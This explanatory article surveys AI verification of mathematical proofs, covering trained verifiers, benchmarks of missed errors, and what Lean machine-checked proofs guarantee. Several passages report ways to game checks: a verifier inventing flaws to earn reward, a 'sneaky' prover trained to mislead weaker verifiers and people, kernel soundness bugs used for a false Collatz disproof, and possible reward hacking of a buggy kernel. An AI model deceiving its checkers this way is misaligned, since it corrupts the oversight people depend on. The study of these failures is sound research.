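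Ten months after R1, DeepSeek returned to checking arguments, this time in proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often judged flawed ones to be valid. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier to list any problems it found in a proof and give it a grade. The verifier's reward was one minus the distance between its grade and the mathematician's.

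This reward has a loophole because it depends only on the grade, not on the criticism. A verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 gets full marks even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms as well, and trained a meta-verifier to decide whether the reported problems exist and justify the grade. They then multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented flaw that the meta-verifier detects earns nothing. The meta-verifier's average score for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to raise that score, so part of the increase may be another case of a model learning to score higher without doing better work.

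The verifier then provided the reward for training a model that writes proofs. This model also had to grade its own work, and its reward depended 76% on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives the full reward of 1. If the proof is worthless, the model can still get 0.24 by describing the flaws accurately, but it gets nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect.

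Better proofs contain subtler errors, so the verifier needed new labels. The team had it analyse each new proof several times, and had the meta-verifier review every analysis that reported a problem. If the review confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If it confirmed no problems, the proof counted as correct. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement but don't give the rate of agreement. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that when writers and evaluators train together, they can adapt to each other while performance on independent tests stalls.

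The main independent evidence comes from competitions. The system kept improving a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or 16 rounds had passed, and mathematicians then graded the best proof. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. The proofs for all the fully solved problems had passed the 64 checks. These results show that the verifier can guide a search to correct proofs of competition difficulty. They don't give a true rejection rate, because the mathematicians graded only the proofs that the search had ranked highest.

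### Arguments written for a weaker verifier

A different approach is to make the arguments easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) learns to judge them. Anil and colleagues proposed such games in 2021, and in 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to language models solving grade-school word problems. The OpenAI team rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. They then trained the verifier on the output of both and repeated the cycle.

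During training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to read also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, whereas training only for right answers had made solutions harder to check. This suggests that arguments a small model can follow are easier for people to follow too. But people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the game also produced a model that was better at misleading them.

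The game still needs labels, and in this experiment they came from known final answers, so a solution that reached the right answer by luck counted as correct. Later methods also train both sides together. In *RL Tango* (2025), Zha and colleagues train a writer alongside a verifier that judges each step but learns only from outcomes. DeepSeekMath-V2 also trains its writer to produce proofs that a verifier accepts, but the two start from the same model and nothing keeps the verifier weak, so the proofs may not be easy for a person to follow.

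### Labels from a proof assistant

The proof assistant Lean can check the steps of a proof, but only in its formal language. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) uses Lean to label proofs in ordinary language. It starts from about 17,800 theorems that already have formal statements. For each one, a Claude model writes a numbered proof in which every sentence is paired with the Lean command that carries it out. The model is not told to make mistakes, and it does not receive Lean's response, so it cannot repair those it makes. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead uses symbolic tools to construct arguments with errors at known places. Planting errors gives more control over their type and position, whereas the errors in LeanPRM are ones a model made while trying to prove the theorem.

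Lean then checks the commands in order. If it accepts all of them, and a second model call confirms that the sentences express the same mathematics, every sentence is labelled correct. If a command fails, the second call classifies the failure as an error in the mathematics or only in the Lean syntax. It may try once to repair a syntax error. If the mathematics is wrong, the sentences before the failure are labelled correct, and the failing sentence and all later ones are labelled incorrect. After filtering, the dataset has 10,634 proofs, of which 6,370 are correct and 4,264 are not, with 152,005 steps, all labelled without human annotators.

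The verifier trained on these proofs sees only the theorem and the sentences. It writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. Its reward is

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, R_step is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a correct proof, R_step is 1 if the verifier passes every step and 0 otherwise.

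In one six-step proof from the dataset, step 5 makes an unjustified claim, so steps 5 and 6 are labelled incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 gets all four correct steps and one of the two incorrect steps right, so R_step = 1 × ½ = 0.5. It also correctly judges the proof flawed, so r = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Because R_step multiplies the two fractions, a verifier can't do well by giving every step the same label. Passing all six steps earns 0, and flagging all six earns only the 0.3 for the verdict.

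Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on LeanPRM and another on PRM800K, with the same method and number of updates. They tested both versions on 200 held-out proofs (LeanPRM-Bench) and on four benchmarks by other groups (Hard2Verify, ProcessBench, PRMBench and IMO-GradingBench). ProcessBench and PRMBench test whether a verifier finds errors in mathematical solutions, and IMO-GradingBench has human grades for olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true acceptance and true rejection rates. Random guessing would score 50%, but a model can score lower here because unreadable output counts as wrong.

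| Benchmark | Score (%) | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | proofs with every step labelled correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | balanced accuracy | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | first error found | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | balanced accuracy | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

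LeanPRM's lead of 74.7 to 60.3 is on proofs from the same pipeline as its training data, which gives it an advantage. The gains of nine to ten points on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence. Training a version of the model on final answers raised the share of validation problems it solved from 30.0% to 47.5%, but did not make it a better verifier. The practical benefit of LeanPRM is still small. When it chose among 16 olympiad proofs, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

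The labels are more reliable for proofs marked correct than for those marked incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another Claude model check the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Many of those failures came from the Lean code, so the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was of that kind. They kept the proofs whose first failure was classed as a mathematical error, although some of those labels were also in doubt. The auditor had also checked 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, and judged 13 of the 30 sound in each class. Most of these were probably valid steps whose Lean version had failed for formal reasons. The two classes make up about half of the remaining proofs labelled incorrect. If the auditor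 is right, at least a fifth of the remaining proofs labelled incorrect have their first error marked at a sound step, and every later step is marked wrong as well.

Some labels are odd for another reason. One proof breaks off after "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i." This definition is harmless, but it is labelled incorrect because the proof is unfinished.

Such labels may help explain why the LeanPRM version scores 8.1 points below the PRM800K version on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that ProcessBench has short solutions like those in PRM800K, and that it counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. LeanPRM marks any unjustified step as an error. A verifier trained on it should therefore flag errors too early, and in a related training run the number of early flags rose from 158 to 379. But sound steps mislabelled as errors would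 have the same effect, and nobody has examined the early flags to find out which explanation is right.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to Lean. PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with short answers, and LeanPRM consists of proofs, so some of the gain may come from training on proofs. Training a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model would test this. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also suggest using their verifier as a reward for models that write proofs. They have not yet tried this, and it would expose the verifier to the pressure that earlier step scorers failed to withstand.

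## How often do AI verifiers miss errors?

The strongest AI verifiers in a 2026 test on advanced mathematics accepted more than a quarter of the flawed proofs and rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. Kong, Wu and colleagues built the test, VerifierBench, from 888 AI-written proofs (*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, 2026). The problems came from university exams, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. The researchers first had a model check each proof several times and dropped those that were trivial to judge, so VerifierBench is harder than a random sample of AI proofs.

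Experts with doctoral-level training then read each proof and recorded fatal errors, which break the whole argument, and recoverable errors, which a small correction can fix. One proof was meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. It shows that any shortest curve must be a circle but not that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal error. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, because every whole number above 1 has a larger square. The proof also mixes two sign conventions for curvature, which is a recoverable error.

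A proof counts as valid only if it has neither kind of error. Accepting a proof whose only error is a harmless sign slip therefore counts as a miss, so the miss rates overstate how often verifiers overlook serious errors.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Score on flawed proofs when the reason also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
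| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Much of the difference between models is in how strict they are. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof but also 62% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 caught far more errors but also rejected valid proofs. In 94 of 95 such rejections analyzed, it was too strict, objecting to things like conventional omissions and harmless choices of notation. Of 112 flawed proofs that it accepted, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, and 25 were incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps.

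The score in the last column also depends on the verifier's reasons. Another model compares them with the expert's comments and gives full credit for finding all the relevant errors. A verifier gets three-quarters of the credit if it finds the main error but misses lesser ones or adds a few false ones, and half if it rejects the proof for largely the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5's 55.1 is therefore an average of partial credits, not the percentage of flawed proofs it rejected for the right reason. That percentage could be as low as 37%, if those rejections all earned full credit and the rest earned half, or as high as the full 73% that it rejected. Users who only want to filter out bad proofs can ignore this column, but it matters if they plan to repair a proof using the verifier's comments.

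### How far to trust an accepted proof

If p is the share of submitted proofs that are valid, a the true acceptance rate and r the true rejection rate, then the chance that an accepted proof is valid is

P(valid | accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

As a verifier, GPT-5.5 accepts 78.9% of valid proofs and rejects 73.3% of flawed ones. If 20 of 100 submitted proofs are valid, it accepts about 16 of them and about 21 of the 80 flawed ones, so only 42% of the proofs it accepts are valid.

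| Valid among submitted proofs | Valid among accepted proofs | Flawed among rejected proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 93% |
| 50% | 75% | 78% |
| 90% | 96% | 28% |

A system that makes many attempts at a very hard problem is closer to the first row. Its users can trust most rejections but need another check on anything the verifier accepts. For a system that is nearly always right, acceptance adds little to what users already know, and most rejections are mistakes. The calculation assumes that a and r are the same in every row, but a strong system's incorrect proofs may contain subtler errors, which would lower r.

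### Older benchmarks and newer models

Scores on easier material can be misleading. In ProcessBench, a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions, and most of the problems have a single final answer.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of them open-ended. Annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it lacked support or built on an earlier mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised step scorer, had a harmonic mean of 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 scored 69.7. Weak verifiers failed because they accepted almost every step.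 GPT-4.1's published averages imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and rejected only about 14% of wrong ones.

Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-5 at judging whole Hard2Verify solutions. Pandit and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 89.7% for GPT-5 in 2025. In 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models as a comparison for their own verifier and measured 81.0% for Claude Opus 5, 83.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 85.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 86.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. The two groups used different prompts, so the lower scores don't show that verifiers got worse.

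Errors in the labels may also hold scores down. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 proofs that graders had marked correct but that GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 3 Pro had rejected. In 27 cases the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed, in 15 it had found a minor one, and in 8 its objection was nonsense. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The researchers were reviewing their own method's apparent mistakes, and they chose cases where a model and a label disagreed, so these figures are not an error rate for the whole benchmark. They do show that a perfect verifier would score below 100% against these labels.

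Experts also disagree about how serious an error is. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 tested models agreed with them. Past a certain point, a higher benchmark score may only mean that a verifier has learned the habits of a particular group of graders.

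### How errors get past a verifier

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways that AI verifiers accept flawed proofs. In one, the verifier repeats the faulty reasoning and approves it. In the other, it detects a gap, fills in the missing argument itself and accepts the proof as though the proof had included it.

Zhou and colleagues found the first pattern in much simpler problems. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the verifier approved it without redoing the calculation. The researchers suspected that the model was already inclined to accept or reject a step before it wrote its check. To test this, they changed the model's internal state at the paragraph break just before each check. Shifting the state towards rejection made the model catch more errors, sometimes with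 a proper recalculation, but also made it reject more correct solutions. Shifting it towards acceptance had the opposite effects.

Silent repair is harder to prevent, because reading any proof involves filling small gaps. A verifier that filled none would reject nearly everything mathematicians write. One of Naik and colleagues' prompts makes use of this habit by telling the model to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needs any repairs.

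The wording of the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Naik and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on human-graded competition proofs, using three prompts from earlier research. Averaged over the prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 87.7% across the models. But a prompt that required strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27.3 points, because the model rejected many more valid proofs. A published true rejection rate therefore may not apply if a user changes the prompt, even with the same model.

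A model can also give different verdicts on the same proof when given the same prompt. Naik and colleagues ran each check three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The smaller models were up to 25 percentage points less consistent than the leading ones. Their rate of accepting flawed proofs was also 13.3 points higher on average, but they rejected valid proofs about as often as the leading models did.

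To reduce missed errors, Naik and colleagues had an AI coding agent search for prompts that target particular faults, such as false lemmas or conclusions that don't follow. Using twelve of these prompts together, gpt-oss-120b correctly identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest one alone. The agent had tuned the prompts on these same proofs, so the figures are optimistic. The prompts were also too strict to use alone, since with some of them the model rejected more than a third of valid proofs.

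A second search produced a more balanced set of prompts. The method runs one general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable. Across the open models, this raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and consistency by up to 15.9, but it requires twelve calls per proof. The gains carried over to models that were not used in the search.

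### Checking the same proof many times

Repeated checks could catch nearly all flawed proofs if their errors were independent. Suppose a verifier with GPT-5.5's acceptance rates checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. A flawed proof would be accepted with probability 0.267⁸, or about 1 in 39,000. However, a valid proof would be accepted with probability 0.789⁸, or about 15%, so the rule would also reject about 85% of valid proofs.

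Kong and colleagues used this rule with a verifier they trained on expert labels, and measured the effect on 94 proofs outside its training data.

| Checks | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Eight, all must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| Eight, if errors were independent | 19 | more than 99.9 |

The eight checks mostly repeated the same verdict, so valid proofs survived, but so did many flawed ones. A single check accepted 23% of flawed proofs, and 15% passed all eight, so about two-thirds of the flawed proofs that passed one check also passed the other seven. If 20% of submitted proofs were valid, the extra checks would raise the valid share among accepted proofs from 47% to 57%, a useful gain that would still leave 43% of accepted proofs flawed.

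Requiring a majority of checks to agree catches fewer errors than accepting a flag from any one of them. If each of nine independent checks has a 30% chance of catching an error, at least one will catch it 96% of the time, but a majority will do so only 10% of the time. Pandit and colleagues found that taking up to 16 votes from a small model with little time to reason worked no better than taking one. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9.

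Making each check different also helps. Huang and colleagues have a model read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it finds an error or after seven checks. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, GPT-5-mini's true rejection rate rose from about 66% to 82%, while its true acceptance rate fell from 92% to 85%. If GPT-5-mini's rejections resemble the 20 the researchers reviewed, part of this fall comes from proofs that only the graders considered valid.

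At the extreme, a program gives the same verdict every time, so rerunning it won't catch an error it missed. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested programs that compare final answers. One of them allows a relative error of 1 in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000.

### Blind spots that models share

Using verifiers from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested their four commercial models on the 200 Lean-labelled proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. Each model labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. If their errors had been independent, all four would be expected to make mistakes in fewer than one proof, but all four made mistakes in the same 26.

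Some of these 26 may be labeling errors. One proof must show that among 1,985 distinct numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a fourth power. Step 5 divides numbers into pairs whose product is a square, on the grounds that such a pair exists whenever more than 512 numbers remain, because the nine possible primes allow only 512 combinations of odd and even exponents. The benchmark labels this step unjustified, but the argument appears sound.

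The gap is in step 6, which counts the square roots of these products as if each pair had a different root. The pairs 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both multiply to 36, so they share the root 6. The gap is easy to repair, because two such pairs already give four numbers whose product is a fourth power (here 6⁴). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the proof and first objected at step 6. That seems to be the right place, but they were marked wrong for objecting one step late. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step. This case therefore counts as a shared mistake, although only two of the models missed the gap.

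The 26 also include the unfinished proof that ends by defining a sum S. All four models accepted each of its 19 steps, although a user would want to know that the proof stops before establishing the theorem.

The models probably share blind spots, but this test found at most 26. Measuring how often two companies' models accept the same flawed proof would show how much protection the second model adds, whereas multiplying their error rates would greatly overstate it.

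### A doubtful result from medicine

Evidence outside mathematics is more limited. Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, tested whether models could judge if a statement follows from a clinical description. One model call solved the problem, another verified the reasoning, and a third revised it. The test had 80 problems, 20 for each of four types of reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the verifier's reported accuracy was 98.0% on claims about cause and effect but only 49.1% on problems that combine several factors. In one of these combined problems, an elderly leukaemia patient receives about five times the standard daily dose of fludarabine for 14 days instead of 5. The drug suits the disease, so the verifier can detect the danger only by considering the dose, schedule and patient together.

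The published figures don't establish such a gap, which would matter because a verifier's overall score would then be a poor guide to its reliability on a particular type of problem. The verifier's accuracy is identical to the solver's initial accuracy for every model and type of reasoning, 32 comparisons in all. The study counts a verifier as correct if it approves reasoning that led to a right answer or objects to reasoning that led to a wrong one, so a verifier that approved everything would get exactly the solver's score. But the third model call, which applies the verifier's corrections, changed 22% to 35% of the combined-factor answers, so the verifier can't have approved everything. The table may repeat the solver's scores by mistake. Whether or not it does, the drop from 98% to 49% reflects how hard the problems were to solve and can't be used to judge how hard they were to check.

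### Is checking easier than solving?

If models can check arguments that they couldn't have produced, a weaker but trusted model could supervise a stronger one. Pandit and colleagues found some support for this when they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own Hard2Verify solutions. On nearly all problems, each model judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had written correctly.

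This comparison is easy to pass, for the same reason as in the clinical study. Suppose six of a solution's ten steps are correct. A verifier that accepts all ten also judges six correctly, so it ties with the solver without checking anything. A verifier that misses three of the four wrong steps but raises no false alarms scores 70%, against the solver's 60%. The result shows that the models flagged more wrong steps than correct steps, but not that checking was easier for them than solving.

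Kong and colleagues ranked eleven models by how well they wrote proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems and by how well they judged other models' proofs of the same theorems. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. Better provers tended to score higher at rejecting flawed proofs (a correlation of 0.78) but to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), so the combined verification score was only weakly related to proving skill (0.21).

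Naik and colleagues nevertheless conclude that checking proofs doesn't require a leading model, since the smaller ones came within about 10 points of the best. The two groups seem to disagree partly because they combine the two rates differently. On VerifierBench, gpt-oss-120b is 9 points behind GPT-5.5 on the ordinary average, which Naik and colleagues use, and 21 points behind on the harmonic mean, which Kong and colleagues prefer. It is much further behind at writing proofs, with 2.2% against 48.9% on the doctoral-level problems, so by the ordinary average a weak prover can be a respectable checker. But gpt-oss-120b accepted 61% of flawed proofs, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5, and that difference matters more than either average to someone who relies on accepted proofs.

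It is also unclear whether learning to write proofs makes a model better at finding errors. The models that write the best proofs tend to be stronger in other ways too, and when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave a small model practice in solving problems, its checking did not improve. Even GPT-5.5 often missed kinds of error in other models' proofs that it rarely made in its own. Incomplete arguments and wrong references to earlier steps accounted for only 2 of its 94 failed proofs, but 25 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted.

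## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof by fixed rules, so it does not repeat mistakes or silently fill gaps, either of which can lead an AI verifier to accept a flawed proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls a proof formal when all of it has been checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer nearly always does the checking.

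Lean is the proof assistant most mathematicians use. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 at Microsoft, and over 700 contributors have since built Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Until recently, people had to translate each proof by hand into code that a proof assistant can check. Translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. AI systems now do this translation, called autoformalisation, far faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

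### A two-line theorem

Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean with the theorem that 2 equals 2:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its statement. The proof comes after `:= by`. Here it is just `sorry`, a placeholder for a proof the author means to write later. Lean accepts `sorry` as a proof of any statement, so the file would also compile if the statement were 2 = 3, although Lean would show a warning in both cases.

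Replacing `sorry` with `rfl`, short for reflexivity, gives a real proof. Lean turns `rfl` into a proof term, an expression that records the complete argument. In Lean a statement is a type, as "whole number" is a type in many programming languages, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The proof term here takes the rule that everything equals itself and applies it to the number 2, which produces an object of type 2 = 2. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, works out the term's type and checks that it matches the statement. The kernel would also accept `rfl` as a proof of 1 + 1 = 2, because both sides compute to the same number, but would reject it as a proof of 2 = 3.

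Longer proofs rely on tactics, which are programs that construct proof terms. An AI system may write thousands of lines that call them. Nobody has to trust the tactics or the AI system, because the kernel checks the finished term. A mistake in a tactic normally causes the kernel to reject the proof rather than accept a false theorem.

The kernel also accepts some axioms without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three, in addition to the rules of the logic. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second allows choosing an element from any nonempty type. The third makes objects equal once a relation has grouped them together. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Lean treats `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom, so it appears in the list even if it was used in an earlier lemma.

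In everyday work, Lean users look only at the blue check marks that the editor puts beside a finished theorem. Lean's reference manual describes this as enough when the author is honestly trying to prove something. But Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, got the marks to appear beside a few lines of nonsense because of a bug in text-handling code outside the kernel. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends much stronger checks for them.

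### Is it the right theorem?

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code: whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the official kernel.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. Buzzard's example is a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile.

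Someone would find this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A misstatement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can be proved. Suppose the code restricted a, b and c to positive numbers but claimed only that *some* n of at least 3 makes the two sides differ. This claim has a very short proof. If a³ + b³ = c³, then c is larger than both a and b, so c⁴ = ca³ + cb³ is larger than a⁴ + b⁴, and the two sides differ at n = 4. Lean would accept this proof, and a reader who didn't notice that "some" should be "every" would think that Lean had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

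A Lean expert can usually spot such a slip in a two-line statement, but other statements depend on far more code. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and he considers the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

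That evidence covers only some mistakes. If the theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list, then a definition of the list that left out a real group would make the theorem false, and no proof would exist. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026 raised the same question on a large scale. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Buzzard gives two figures for the papers with Lean code, "around 45%" (about 325) and 290 (40%). The second is probably safer because it is an exact count. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra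 problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalisations were finished.

OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean protects against such errors, because about 60% of the papers had no Lean code, and three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in five. If one shared error caused all three retractions, the chance is closer to 60%.

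Even if the formal and written statements match, the kernel has checked only the formal proof, which may differ from the written one. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes this argument about another OpenAI result.

### Compiling the code and comparing the statement

Compiling is routine for a small project but not for the largest AI-written ones. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

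Code that compiles may still prove something other than the advertised theorem. Somewhere in 13 million lines, an author could redefine "Fermat's Last Theorem" to mean 2 = 2 and prove that with `rfl`. The theorem's name and list of axioms would both look normal. An author could also add an extra axiom, though the list would show it. Lean's `comparator` tool guards against both. Someone writes a short file containing only the statement and importing only trusted definitions, and the tool checks that the project proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms.

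Artificial Wasteland, a website whose pages AI agents write, has asked all four questions about 26 of its own Lean files. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file, although two of them needed repairs before they would compile under the newest release of Lean. More seriously, thirteen statements in the site's descriptions of the files claimed more than the files proved, and no kernel could have found these errors. The sample is small, and AI agents did the reading.

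### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's last question is about the kernel itself, and an episode in July 2026 shows why he asks it. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody had found a counterexample.

On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a soundness bug in its kernel, meaning a bug that lets the kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At about the same time, Jeremy Chen reported an unrelated bug in nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, and nanoda's maintainers fixed it.

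On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method could also have proved the conjecture. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

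The fault was in how the kernel handled nested data types, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. To process such a type, the kernel generates a simpler helper type. If none of the original type's data used a parameter, the helper type omitted it and the kernel never checked it, so an expression supplied for that parameter could break the rules unnoticed. Nanoda did check such expressions, but its older version had a different flaw, and the Collatz proof used an expression that exploited it. An up-to-date copy of Nanoda should have rejected the proof.

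Nobody would have triggered this by accident, because Lean's ordinary front end catches the bad expression. Someone would have to bypass it and send the definition directly to the kernel. Some people therefore suggested restricting the features that make this possible. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also alter the compiled files or the computer's memory, and the kernel has to refuse bad definitions however they reach it.

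Kumar thinks the proof matched a recently reported gap in nanoda by coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. This is somewhat reassuring about current agents, but training a model on whether the kernel accepts its proofs could still lead to reward hacking if the kernel has a bug.

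### What an independent checker adds

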